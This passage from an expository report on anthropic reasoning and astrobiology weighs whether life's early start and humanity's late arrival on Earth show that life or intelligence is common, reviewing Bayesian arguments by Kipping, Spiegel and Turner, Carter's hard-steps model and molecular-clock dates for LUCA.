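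Bostrom and Ćirković answer with a second story, which is closer to the question of how common life is. Both theories now give the universe the same size, so Olum's penalty for size does not apply, but one has observers spread a trillion times more densely. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on the theory with more observers. An experiment then favors the other theory, and he loses. The experiment misleads only one time in a million, but he started with odds of a trillion to one, so he still gives the other theory a chance of only one in a million and gladly bets again.

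Neal thinks this kind of confidence is reasonable when theories differ only in the density of observers. Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow region of the galaxy, containing perhaps a tenth of its stars. On the rival theory, they form everywhere. Neal imagines intelligent beings made of plasma who live in the atmosphere of every star, with or without planets. The ones in our Sun do not know where in the galaxy they are. They would have existed whether or not humans did, so when they discover us, they have found an inhabited planet around what to them is an ordinary star. Their discovery favors the rival theory by a factor of 10. If they share all their information with us, it would be strange for us to draw a different conclusion.

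Neal admits that this does not refute SSA. Humans and star-beings who both use SSA will agree if they include each other in the reference class. But their conclusions about planets then depend on the number of star-beings, which seems irrelevant. This is a good objection to SSA but a less convincing argument for FNC, because real humans have not been discovered by anyone who would have existed anyway, and the dispute is about what to infer without such an observer.

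Neal also points out that we know more than Alice does in her cell, because we have seen no sign of other civilizations. Let q be the chance that a species like ours arises, and let cq be the expected number of other species that would by now have settled on Earth or made themselves known. The probability that we exist and have heard from nobody is then proportional to

q × e^(−cq),

which is greatest when cq = 1. FNC therefore stops favouring higher densities once neighbours would probably have reached us. Since the limit applies to observers, life itself could be common and intelligence rare, or the other way round, so the 99.9% figure for θ no longer follows.

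This makes FNC less extreme, but not by enough. With a log-uniform prior on q, the probability that q is more than a thousand times below its best value is still only about 0.1%. People could almost rule out rare observers from their own existence alone, before any biologist had studied how difficult the steps are. Shulman and Bostrom say the choice between these rules is unsettled, and that SIA supports the easy evolution of intelligence on "almost a priori grounds". That seems a good reason to distrust SIA here.

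### Whitmire's reply to Carter

Daniel Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, thinks that Carter's argument fails for a different reason, the "problem of old evidence" that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once people know that something happened, its probability is 1 under every hypothesis, so it apparently cannot support any of them. This can't be right, because astronomers already knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein published general relativity, and it still counted in favour of his theory. The remedy is to ask how probable the evidence was before it came in. For example, after a coin lands heads three times in a row, the likelihood of that result if the coin is fair is still 1/8.

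Whitmire argues that Carter gets a likelihood of 1 only because he already knows that Earth has life. Whitmire instead calculates the likelihood from the standpoint of the early Earth, when it was one lifeless planet among many similar ones.

To put numbers on this, he compares the time that life typically needs to arise with the time that a planet stays habitable. Life's timescale depends mainly on chemistry, and habitability mainly on the star. Timescales that depend on different physics are rarely close. Of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, for example, only 38 are within a factor of ten of one year. So life probably needs either much less time than a planet has or much more. If it needs much less, the early Earth was almost certain to produce life, and the likelihood is about 1. If it needs much more, Whitmire puts the likelihood below 1/10. With equal priors, the probability that abiogenesis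 is fast is

1 ÷ (1 + 1/10) ≈ 0.91,

or higher if the second likelihood is smaller. The Bayes factor is at least 10. Whitmire does not rely on how early life appeared, which has selection effects of its own.

Carter's supporters would reject treating the early Earth as a typical lifeless planet. Its chemistry may have been typical, but we are discussing it rather than another planet only because it later produced us. Similarly, a winning lottery ticket is like any other before the draw, but a television programme that interviews the winner chooses her after the draw, and calculating her odds from an earlier date does not change how it chose her.

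Carter's likelihood of 1 also doesn't depend on the evidence being old. A farmer who did the calculation before setting the mousetrap would still expect it to catch a mouse under either theory. The coin is different because whoever tossed it would have seen the result even if it had landed tails.

Whitmire's closest analogy is a person who wonders whether their parents were using contraception when they were conceived. Suppose the chance of conceiving is 85% a year without contraception and 1% with it. Given equal priors, the probability that the parents used none is about 99%. This is correct because the population includes both kinds of couple, and those without contraception have most of the babies. All four rules give the same answer. The origin of life differs because the question is whether it is easy on Earth-like planets in general or hard on all of them.

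Whitmire does consider a version that matches, where conception is either easy or hard for humans in general, and he again gets 0.91. But everyone alive would have been conceived even if conception were hard for everybody, so someone who knew only that they existed could not tell whether it was easy or hard.

Whitmire's likelihood is really the probability, θ, that a given site produces life. It therefore favours common life in the same proportion as SIA and FNC do, and leads to the same presumptuous conclusions. His method would give a Bayes factor of about a trillion, not 10, against the hypothesis that life typically takes a trillion times longer to arise than planets last. In his conclusion, Whitmire accepts that having to find ourselves on a planet with life shows only that the probability of abiogenesis is not zero.

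### Rare life and many histories

Our existence can still be evidence about some things. Whitmire mentions the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago, which our existence refutes. Baxter's *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) uses an argument of this kind to reach a much more ambitious conclusion.

Baxter defines a history as a complete course of physical events. If only one history is real, and almost all possible histories are lifeless, it is surprising that the real one has life. In Everettian quantum mechanics, often called "many-worlds", the possible outcomes of a quantum event all occur, in different branches of reality. With so many real histories, life could be very unlikely in each and still almost certain to occur somewhere. Baxter concludes that if life is rare enough, its existence favours many histories over one.

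Every exact history is improbable, as is every exact order of a shuffled deck, so improbability alone proves nothing. Baxter's evidence is that reality includes some life-bearing history, which would be surprising in the way a royal flush is.

FIC leads to a similar result. If θφ is 10^−30 and the universe has 10^22 sites, the chance that any observers exist is about 1 in 100 million. With 10^40 sites, observers are practically certain to exist. Alice's existence would therefore favour the larger universe by a factor of about 100 million. SIA would favour it by a factor of 10^18, because under SIA this factor keeps growing with the number of sites even after the existence of observers is practically certain.

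One objection is that we should take the existence of observers for granted, as Carter does. Baxter replies that doing so removes what needs explaining. A more serious objection is that the branches in Everettian quantum mechanics have different weights, which serve as probabilities. If a branch of tiny weight can explain life, it can also explain any freak laboratory result, and no experiment could count against the theory. Baxter answers that weights matter for what a typical observer should expect to see, and that why there are any observers is a different question. It is not obvious that the two questions can be separated so neatly.

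Baxter also accepts that the many histories need not be quantum ones. A large enough number of planets in a single universe would serve the same purpose, and astronomers already have independent evidence of a great many planets.

None of this makes life more likely to be common, since the argument starts by supposing that life is rare. It gives some reason to expect that we are alone. If the expected number of independent origins of life in a history is 0.01, a history with any life has only about a 0.5% chance of a second origin.

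### The reference class problem

Anyone who uses SSA or FIC has to choose a reference class. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) defines it as the group of observers similar enough to us for this kind of reasoning to be valid, which leaves open how similar they have to be. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković phrases the problem as "what counts as an observer?" and writes that it has plagued the whole field.

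Neal uses the theory that bacteria are intelligent to show how much the choice of reference class can matter. Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans. If the reference class is all intelligent beings, SSA counts against the theory by a factor of 10^21, because if the theory were true, you would almost certainly be a bacterium. If the class is all humans, SSA does not count against it. Neal objects that choosing a class does not express a belief about the world, so it should not affect what anyone believes about bacteria. The size of the class cancels out when SSA is combined with SIA, which is one of the attractions of Neal's own rule.

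Brewer and colleagues claim to dissolve the problem for FIC. Suppose that Alice wants to know what share of the British population is Welsh. If her reference class is everyone in the United Kingdom, her likelihood is again that share. If her class is everyone in the world, her likelihood is the Welsh share of the world's population, but this breaks up into two factors:

Welsh share of the world = UK share of the world × Welsh share of the UK.

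The last factor is the one she had before. The other concerns a different unknown, and if her priors for the two unknowns are independent, it doesn't change her conclusion about Wales. Brewer and colleagues argue that the problem only seemed serious because people had written their equations in terms of population sizes instead of shares.

They add that the class must be large enough for the question. To learn about the Welsh share of the UK, Alice needs a class that includes the whole UK. If her class contains only herself, her selection is certain and adds no information, so FIC turns into FNC and becomes presumptuous again.

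This works well for populations of people, but it is much less convincing for the abundance of life. The unknown θ is the share of *sites* that have life. By the rule about Wales, Alice's class should include all the sites, even the lifeless ones. Her site is then one of N, so her selection has a probability of 1/N, and the likelihood is

Nθφε × 1/N = θφε.

This is proportional to θ, so Alice is again 99.9% sure that θ is above 0.001. Brewer and colleagues avoid this result by taking conscious observers as the class. They say a different class would be unlikely to change the answer, but choosing sites changes it completely.

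It makes sense to leave out the lifeless sites, because nobody could have been reasoning from one. But this is Carter's own premise, that observers can exist only where life has arisen. FIC agrees with Carter because Brewer and colleagues build that premise into the reference class. Whitmire treats the early Earth as a typical lifeless planet, so his reference class is in effect all sites, and that choice produces his Bayes factor of 10.

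## What life's early start on Earth shows

The date life began may be more informative than the fact that it began. Observers will always find life on their own planet, but it could have started early or late. On Earth it seems to have started more than three billion years ago, within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable. The astrophysicist Charley Lineweaver told Physics World that this is probably the best data we have on the chance of life elsewhere, and that it "deserves to be squeezed as much as possible".

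### A lottery with an early winner

*Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life Is Common?* (Lineweaver and Davis, 2002) compares the origin of life to a daily lottery with an unknown chance, q, of winning on a given day. In a group of gamblers who have all won at least once within twelve days, one picked at random turns out to have won within the first three. Most of the group will have won that early if q is high, but only about a quarter will have if q is very low, because the wins will then be spread evenly over the twelve days. An early win is therefore some evidence for a high q. Because everyone in the group has won, the comparison allows for the fact that we had to find ourselves on a planet with life.

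For the Earth, one "day" is the longest time that life could have taken to appear, which Lineweaver and Davis put at about 600 million years. They calculate that if q is 0.30, 93% of Earth-like planets would have life by the Earth's present age, and 32% of those would have acquired it in the first period. If q is 0.03, only 20% would have life, and 14% of those would have acquired it in the first period. The Earth's early start therefore favours the higher value by a factor of about 2.3 (32 to 14). They conclude with 95% confidence that life arises on more than 13% of Earth-like planets older than about a billion years.

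Flambaum (2003) objected that evolution had to pass through about ten crucial steps between the first organisms and humans. Because those steps take a long time, he argued, life had to start early for us to be here now, however improbable its start was. Lineweaver and Davis (2003), in *On the Nonobservability of Recent Biogenesis*, replied that this only rules out a recent start. If life had taken a billion years longer to begin, we might have evolved a billion years later and found that the Earth was 5.6 billion years old. They admitted that this argument had not entirely convinced them, so for the 13% figure they assumed that life could have taken at most two periods to appear.

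That assumption makes the arithmetic short enough to check. Among planets where life starts within two periods, the share where it starts in the first is

q ÷ (1 − (1 − q)²) = 1 ÷ (2 − q).

This probability is 1/2 if life is extremely rare and 1 if it is certain, so the evidence cannot favour any value of q over another by more than a factor of 2. It is odd that such weak evidence could rule out every value of q below 13%.

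### The hidden prior

Most of the confidence came from the prior. In an appendix, Lineweaver and Davis state that their limits assume a uniform prior for q. Such a prior gives q a 95% chance of being above 0.05 before any evidence is considered. A value of 0.05 per period means a chance of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, over two periods. The prior alone therefore gives 95% confidence that life arises on more than 9.75% of these planets, and the Earth's early start raises that lower limit only to 13%.

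Brewer (2008) identified the problem with a uniform prior in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*. Such a prior treats a q between 0.49 and 0.51 as being as plausible as a q between 0 and 0.02. It gives almost no weight to values like one in a million, which anyone ignorant of how life begins ought to take seriously. If we instead give the same probability to every power of ten from one in ten billion up to 1, we start with an 88% chance that life arises on fewer than 13% of the planets. Taking life's early start into account lowers that chance only to 86%.

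Brewer prefers to ask how long life would take, on average, to appear on a planet like the early Earth. The likelihood is highest when this waiting time is close to the time life actually took, which he takes to be 250 million years. It falls for longer waiting times and is nearly level beyond about two billion years. The peak is only about six times as high as the level part. Brewer concludes that if life is extraordinarily rare, we would have to be "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so" to see such an early start.

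### Spiegel and Turner's likelihood

Spiegel and Turner traced the 13% result to the same hidden prior. They treat the origin of life as an event that can happen at any moment, with a constant rate λ, so the chance that it has happened after a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). They accept that life began through a long chain of events, but think nobody knows enough about the chain to justify a more detailed model.

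Two lengths of time enter the calculation. Δt1 is the longest that life can have taken to appear once the Earth was habitable. Δt2 is the longest it could have taken while still leaving time for us to evolve by now. We can exist only if life began within Δt2, so the likelihood is the chance that it began within Δt1, given that it began within Δt2:

L(λ) = (1 − e^(−λΔt1)) ÷ (1 − e^(−λΔt2)).

When λ is very large, both exponentials vanish and the likelihood is 1. When λ is very small, 1 − e^(−x) is almost exactly x, so λ cancels and the likelihood is Δt1/Δt2. The Bayes factor for a very high rate over a very low one is the first limit divided by the second, or Δt2/Δt1.

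Suppose many people watch the sky for three hours, and only those who see a meteor write to a newspaper. One letter-writer saw her first meteor within twelve minutes. During a heavy meteor shower, almost everyone would see one that soon. If meteors are very rare, hardly anyone sees more than one, and it is equally likely to come at any time, so only 1 letter-writer in 15 sees it in the first twelve minutes. Her early sighting is therefore evidence for a shower, because it is about 15 times as likely during a shower as when meteors are very rare. But the figure is 1 in 15 whether people see a meteor on one night in a thousand or one in a billion, so her letter doesn't help us decide between those two rates.

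Fifteen is also the Bayes factor in the case that Spiegel and Turner call optimistic. Their cases differ in how quickly life appeared and how long it could have taken, in billions of years:

| Case | Δt1 | Δt2 | Bayes factor, high λ over low λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Optimistic | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Hypothetical | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |

Either of two assumptions leads to the conservative case. One is that intelligent beings need at least 3.1 billion years to evolve from the first life. The other is that the Earth could produce life only in its first 1.4 billion years. Lineweaver and Davis had already recognized a problem like the second. If life needed the heat of early asteroid impacts, for example, it started early wherever it started at all, so its early start on Earth is uninformative. There is no direct evidence that life began within 10 million years, as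 the hypothetical case requires. By one common convention, a Bayes factor below 10 gives no strong reason to prefer either hypothesis, so Spiegel and Turner call 15 borderline.

### Three ways of not knowing the rate

People can express the same ignorance in ways that contradict each other. If you know only that a vehicle's speed is between 1 and 100 kilometres an hour, you could treat every speed as equally probable, which gives it about a 50% chance of covering 100 kilometres within two hours. You could instead treat every journey time from 1 to 100 hours as equally probable, which gives it about a 1% chance.

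Spiegel and Turner's first two priors for λ differ in the same way. The uniform prior makes every rate up to 1,000 per billion years equally probable. A rate below 0.001 is then a hundred times less likely than a rate below 0.1, which is a strong assumption about chemistry for a prior meant to be neutral. The inverse prior makes every average waiting time from a million years to a trillion equally probable, and most of the times in that range are very long. The third prior is log-uniform, which gives each tenfold range of rates the same probability.

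The next table shows the chance, under each prior, that λ is below 1 per billion years in the optimistic case. The figures were calculated for this report using Spiegel and Turner's formula.

| Prior | Range of λ | Chance that λ < 1, before the evidence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Log-uniform | 0.001 to 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| Inverse | 0.001 to 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

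Life's early start on Earth barely changes the conclusions people reach with the uniform and inverse priors, and those conclusions are opposite. It makes much more difference with the log-uniform prior, which Spiegel and Turner prefer because it represents ignorance of even the order of magnitude of the rate at which life arises.

To get the 9%, picture the likelihood plotted against the power of ten of λ. The range from 10^−3 to 10^3 covers six powers of ten, three on each side of λ = 1, and the posterior probability of each side is its share of the area under the curve. Below λ = 1, the likelihood stays near its minimum of 1/15 for most of the way and reaches 0.19 at the end, so the area is 0.248. Above λ = 1, it climbs to 1 and the area is 2.470. Therefore

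P(λ < 1) = 0.248 ÷ (0.248 + 2.470) ≈ 9%.

Spiegel and Turner report about 12% for this case. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it does not affect their argument.

The choice of lower limit matters much more. Spiegel and Turner also try 10^−22 per billion years, roughly the rate at which life would arise once in the observable universe. This adds nineteen powers of ten, each with an area of 1/15, for a total of 1.267. The same calculation now gives

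P(λ < 1) = (0.248 + 1.267) ÷ (0.248 + 1.267 + 2.470) ≈ 38%.

The early start is about equally strong evidence in both calculations, multiplying the odds on a rate above 1 by 10 in the first and 12 in the second. But the prior chance of a lower rate rises from 3 in 6 in the first to 22 in 25 in the second. Even after taking the early start into account, someone who starts from the wider range gives an 18% chance to rates below 10^−11, which by Spiegel and Turner's estimate would mean at most about one origin of life in our galaxy.

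Nobody knows where the lower limit should be. As it moves towards zero, the chance that λ is below 1 moves towards 100%, and with no lower limit the probabilities cannot add up to 1. Brewer had found the same problem with waiting times, and concluded that the data could not support any definite range without outside information about how rare life can be.

### Kipping's comparison of fast and slow

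David Kipping thinks that an answer that depends on an arbitrary limit is not objective. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, he therefore compares two hypotheses instead of estimating λ: that life typically takes much less time to start than the gap before its first known trace, or that it typically takes much more. He also treats the time intelligence needs to emerge as unknown, whereas Spiegel and Turner tried several fixed values. He replaces their cut-off at the present day with T, the whole period in which the Earth can support beings like us, which he takes to be about 5.3 billion years, with 0.9 billion still to come.

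Let t be the time from when the Earth became habitable to the earliest trace of life, and suppose that intelligence typically evolves slowly. If life typically starts almost at once, intelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in T. Life on Earth could have begun at any point during t, so we know how long intelligence took to evolve only to within t. The chance of matching the Earth's record is therefore t/T.

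If life is slow as well, every combination of the two times that fits into T is equally likely. On a graph with life's time on one axis and intelligence's on the other, these combinations fill a triangle of area T²/2. The combinations that match the Earth's record fill a square of area t², so the chance of a match is 2t²/T². Dividing the first chance by the second gives

(t/T) ÷ (2t²/T²) = T/(2t).

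The 2 comes from Flambaum's selection effect. When a slow origin of life and a slow evolution of intelligence both have to fit into T, life tends to start in the earlier part, which makes an early start less surprising. If intelligence typically evolves faster than this, the ratio is higher, so T/(2t) is a minimum. (The formula needs a correction when the first trace of life is late enough for the square to stick out of the triangle.)

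In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) applies the formula to successively older evidence. He counts from 4.404 billion years ago, by which time the oceans had formed.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age, billions of years | t, billions of years | Minimum odds, fast to slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered microbial structures in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
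| Carbon in a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 0.3 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Estimated date of LUCA | 4.2 | 0.2 | 13 to 1 |

Only the last figure passes 10 to 1, the usual threshold for "strong" evidence. Kipping tests whether this result depends on his other assumptions. If the Earth stays habitable for 1.8 billion more years instead of 0.9 billion, the odds rise to about 15 to 1. Even if an unknown civilization had already arisen in the Cambrian period, 535 million years ago, the odds would not fall below 10 to 1 for any value of T.

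Kipping notes in his earlier paper that the formula would have favoured a slow origin if the oldest traces of life were less than 680 million years old.

### Dating LUCA

Kipping counts microfossils about 3.5 billion years old as the oldest undisputed direct evidence of life, and they give odds of only 2.8 to 1. The zircon contains carbon with the light isotopic signature that living things produce, but geologists dispute where the carbon came from. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, warns more generally that researchers who interpret ancient chemical traces need to consider non-living influences. The increase to 13 to 1 therefore depends on a date that nobody has established directly from rock.

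Biologists estimate LUCA's age with a molecular clock. Genes accumulate changes over time, so the number of differences between two species gives a rough measure of how long ago their lineages split. Fossils of known age show how quickly the changes build up. The method is least reliable at the base of the tree of life, because there is nothing older to check it against.

Moody and colleagues tried to get around this by using five pairs of genes that had duplicated before LUCA. LUCA passed both copies on to its descendants, so each pair records the split between bacteria and archaea twice, and the two records must give the same date. They also used 13 calibrations from fossils and ancient chemistry. They assumed that LUCA lived at least 2.95 billion years ago, because of early chemical signs of photosynthesis, and after the collision that formed the Moon about 4.51 billion years ago, which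 would have sterilized the planet. One version of the clock dated LUCA to between 4.09 and 4.32 billion years ago, and another to between 4.18 and 4.33 billion. Leaving out each gene in turn hardly changed the dates, though their composite range is wider, at 3.94 to 4.52 billion years ago.

These results depend partly on the maximum age researchers allow. *ATP synthase evolution on a cross-braced dated tree of life* (2023) dates LUCA to 4.46 billion years ago, with an uncertainty range that reaches back to the Moon-forming collision. This suggests the clock's rate of change is too slow near the base of the tree, so that the estimate requires more time than the Earth has had. Another study, which set the maximum at 3.9 billion years, got an age of 3.42 to 4.05 billion years. Some researchers had chosen a low maximum because they thought asteroids sterilized the Earth around then. Moody and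 colleagues reject this limit because the evidence for such a bombardment comes from the Moon and is in doubt.

Without a maximum age, the clock can produce impossible dates. *An estimate of the deepest branches of the tree of life* (2022) describes an analysis that used 381 genes to date LUCA to between 3.6 and 4.2 billion years ago. When the analysis used only genes for the cell's protein-making machinery, the date was about 7 billion years ago, before the solar system existed. *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* (2025) studies the enzymes that match amino acids to the genetic code. If these enzymes had evolved at a steady average pace, life would have begun at least 3 billion years before the Earth formed. Two of Moody and colleagues' five gene pairs encode such enzymes.

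Goldman and Becerra (2024), in *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, regard the work of Moody and colleagues as a significant advance. They also point out that the new date for LUCA, if correct, leaves only 100 to 200 million years for life to evolve from its origin to an organism as complex as some modern bacteria. Other researchers have not settled on the date. *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems* (2026) starts from the assumption that LUCA could have lived at any time from 4.4 to 3.5 billion years ago.

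Kipping says his result is conditional on the date, and small changes in the date alter it considerably. If LUCA lived 4.09 billion years ago, the recent end of Moody and colleagues' main estimate, T/(2t) is 8.4. If it lived 3.94 billion years ago, the recent end of their composite range, T/(2t) is 5.7. The evidence still favours a fast origin, but whether it is "strong" depends on a difference of about a hundred million years, which molecular clocks cannot yet resolve.

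### Why 13 to 1 leaves very low rates open

Even if the date is right, the factor of 13 applies equally to every slow hypothesis. A rate of 0.01 per billion years and a rate of 10^−20 give an early start the same probability. The evidence therefore makes both rates 13 times less likely relative to a fast rate but doesn't change the odds between them, so it can't help determine whether "slow" means one planet in a hundred or one in the observable universe. Someone who began with even odds between fast and slow ends with a 7% chance that life is slow to start.

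Kipping is right that his Bayes factor does not depend on how someone spreads probability among the slow rates. But, like his earlier factor of 3, it equals the odds of a fast origin only for someone who thought fast and slow origins equally likely beforehand.

Kipping also proposes a prior that needs no arbitrary limits. It applies to f, the fraction of times that life would appear if we could rerun the Earth's history, and is proportional to

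1 ÷ √(f(1 − f)).

This prior is symmetric around one half and gives extra weight to values near zero and one. Kipping chose it because he thinks life is probably either very common or very rare, since it would take a coincidence for the laws of nature to make about half of all attempts succeed. But the extra weight is modest. The prior gives only about a 0.06% chance that f is below one in a million, so it nearly excludes very rare life before any evidence. A related prior, named after J. B. S. Haldane, puts far more weight on the extremes, but its probabilities do not add up to a finite total.

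Brewer and colleagues find that Brewer's and Kipping's likelihoods are compatible. Brewer treats the present date as background knowledge and counts only the date of life's origin as evidence, while Kipping counts both dates. In the paper's simplified version, life starts after 0.5 billion years, and the Earth could have produced it at any time in 10 billion years. Counting the present date as evidence raises the likelihood's peak from about three times the height of its flat part to about seven times. FIC adds only its weak factor for the existence of any observers. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start does not rule out the pessimistic possibilities.

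### Only for planets like the early Earth

In all these calculations, λ is the rate at which life starts under the conditions of the early Earth. Suppose life starts quickly on the one rocky planet in a million that has some rare combination of minerals, and never starts on the others. Every observer would then live on one of those rare planets and find that life there had started early. Observers would find the same if life started quickly on every rocky planet. The early start is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it doesn't favour either.

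Spiegel and Turner make a similar point about less extreme variation. If λ varies from planet to planet, planets with a high λ are more likely to produce observers, so observers who estimate λ from their own planet will tend to get a value that is too high for an average planet.

Lineweaver and Davis think it plausible that many planets resemble the Earth closely enough to have the same chance of life. They list temperature, water, atmosphere, crust and other conditions that probably affect the origin of life, and note that the Earth does not seem unusual in any of them. Their view is reasonable if the chance of life changes gradually with conditions. They accept that it fails if the chemistry is extremely sensitive to some unknown peculiarity of the early Earth, because only near-copies of the Earth would have the same chance of life.

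Life may also have begun somewhere else. *Does Life's Rapid Appearance Imply a Martian Origin?* argues that if the origin of life requires very improbable steps, its early appearance on Earth could be evidence that it came from Mars in rocks thrown out by impacts. Kipping calculates that Mars could have had oceans about 100 million years before Earth, which would lower his odds to between 9 and 10.5 to 1. In *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, Endres (2025) thinks the barriers to forming a first cell in the time available are formidable, and leaves open the speculative idea that an alien civilization seeded Earth. Someone who already believes that life is very hard to start can therefore take an early date as a reason to doubt that it started here, whereas Kipping takes it as a sign that life starts easily.

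Kipping says his result does not show that life is common, since conditions like the Earth's could be extremely rare. Better dates could raise his odds, but even proof that life began within a million years of the first oceans would not show how many planets ever had the right conditions.

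## What the late arrival of intelligence shows

Life began early in the Earth's habitable period, but humans arrived late in it. The oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago, and by one forecast the brightening Sun will make the planet unfit for complex life in another 0.9 billion years. Humans therefore appeared when 83% of the habitable period had passed. Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this lateness is evidence that intelligent life is rare.

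### Two durations that happen to match

Carter, like Whitmire, saw no reason why the time evolution takes to produce intelligence should be similar to the time a star burns hydrogen. But humans appeared when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, and the Sun burns hydrogen for about 10 billion years, so the two times differ by only a factor of about two.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three possibilities Carter considered. If evolution typically needs much less time to produce intelligent life than the Sun provides, we should find ourselves on a young Earth, because Carter could think of nothing that would have delayed us. If it typically needs about the same time, the match is a coincidence, which he thought implausible. If it typically needs much more, most planets run out of time.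 The few that produce observers must do so before their stars make them uninhabitable, and most will do so fairly late. Carter preferred this last explanation, in which the match is a selection effect.

### Why hard steps are evenly spaced

Carter supposed that evolution is slow because it has to pass through a few "hard steps", changes that intelligent life requires but that are unlikely to happen in the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen, where the chance is about 24%.

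Suppose that many anglers each have twelve hours to catch a rare fish and then, using it as bait, an even rarer one. The first kind bites about once a year and the second about once a century, so hardly anyone catches both. The few who succeed catch the first fish after four hours on average and the second four hours later, with four hours left. The second catch takes them no longer on average than the first, even though the second fish is much rarer.

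To see why, suppose that n steps have to happen in order within a window of length T, and that each has a rate λ so low that it would probably not happen in that time. The chance that the steps fall within short intervals, each of length dt, around any particular set of times is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × (dt)ⁿ.

The times themselves do not appear in this expression, so every ordered set of times is equally likely. If all the steps succeed, their dates are therefore like the positions of n darts thrown at random at a line of length T and numbered from left to right. The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and each piece has the same average length:

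T ÷ (n + 1).

The end pieces are no different from the others, because we would get the same pieces by throwing n + 1 darts at a circle and cutting it open at one of them. The last piece is the time left after the final step.

The rates have cancelled out, so a step that typically takes 100 billion years and one that typically takes a trillion times longer leave the same pattern of dates on the planets where they succeed. The dates can therefore help us work out how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

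### How many steps fit

Solving the formula for n gives n = T ÷ (time left) − 1. If 0.9 billion years remain of a 5.3-billion-year window, n is 4.9, or about five steps. If 1.8 billion years remain of a 6.2-billion-year window, n is 2.4, or two to three steps. The next table shows how n changes with the forecast, with each window starting 4.4 billion years ago.

| Time left, billions of years | Whole window, billions of years | Number of hard steps that fits |
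|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 1.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| 5.0 | 9.4 | 0.9 |

The last row is close to Carter's original assumption that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, which led him to propose only one or two hard steps. Later forecasts are much shorter. Kipping explains in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* that as the Sun brightens, rocks weather faster and remove carbon dioxide from the air. Below about 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, plants can't photosynthesize, and animals lose both their food and their oxygen. Mills and colleagues cite models that put the end of habitability between 1.0 and 1.9 billion years away. Carter accepts that two steps would be a better bet than five or six if 2 billion years or more remain.

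Even with a perfect forecast, we could infer little about the number of steps from one arrival date. If the last of n hard steps comes after a fraction x of the window, the likelihood is proportional to n × x^(n−1). For x = 0.83, this expression equals 1 for one step, 2.4 for five and 1.5 for twelve. Our date therefore favours five steps over one by a factor of only 2.4. Brewer and colleagues similarly call our nearness to the end of the window "weak evidence" that intelligence evolves slowly.

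The date is much stronger evidence against a fast process running at a constant rate. If intelligence typically took 100 million years to evolve from the first life, the chance of waiting 4 billion years for it would be e^(−40), or about 4 in a billion billion. Carter's argument depends on the rate being constant.

Carter also tried to identify the steps. He listed the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria (about 3.5 billion years ago), cells with nuclei (between 2.5 and 1.8 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion), large animals (0.6 billion) and human civilization. The average gap is about 0.8 billion years, close to the time he thought was left. He counted six steps if life began on Mars, where it could have had longer to get started, and five if everything happened on Earth.

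The five candidates that Mills and colleagues found to be most popular are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps that average 0.84 billion years and have a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Roughly even spacing fits the model, but these gaps are more regular than it predicts. Five points placed at random on a line of 5.3 billion years would have gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.75 billion. Researchers chose these candidates after seeing their dates, and several researchers wanted evenly spaced ones, so the regularity is poor evidence.

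An early origin of life does not fit even spacing very well, but it does not rule out a hard origin, because the first of five hard steps would happen within 200 million years about 17% of the time. Extra hard steps also weaken the case for an easy origin. Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 come from T/(2t), where the 2 counts the origin of life and a single later step to intelligence. With four later steps, the same reasoning gives T/(5t), or about 5 to 1.

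### Estimating how hard the steps were

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead chose up to four transitions (the origins of life, of cells with nuclei, of sex and of intelligence) and estimated how long each typically takes. They gave each typical time a log-uniform prior between roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10^10 billion years. Like Spiegel and Turner, they adjusted the likelihood because we could not have observed a failure.

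Each choice of typical times implies a chance that an Earth-like planet produces intelligent life before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The table gives the probability that this chance exceeds 1%, one in 10^12 or one in 10^24, before and after taking the dates into account.

| Transitions | Above 1% | Above 1 in 10^12 | Above 1 in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
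| Life, nuclei, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
| Life, nuclei, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

The dates matter a great deal in the first column, because a fast step at a constant rate would not have taken hundreds of millions of years. But, like the date of life's origin, they cannot distinguish a slow step from an astronomically slow one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that only the prior can do that, and that any upper limit on the prior is open to dispute.

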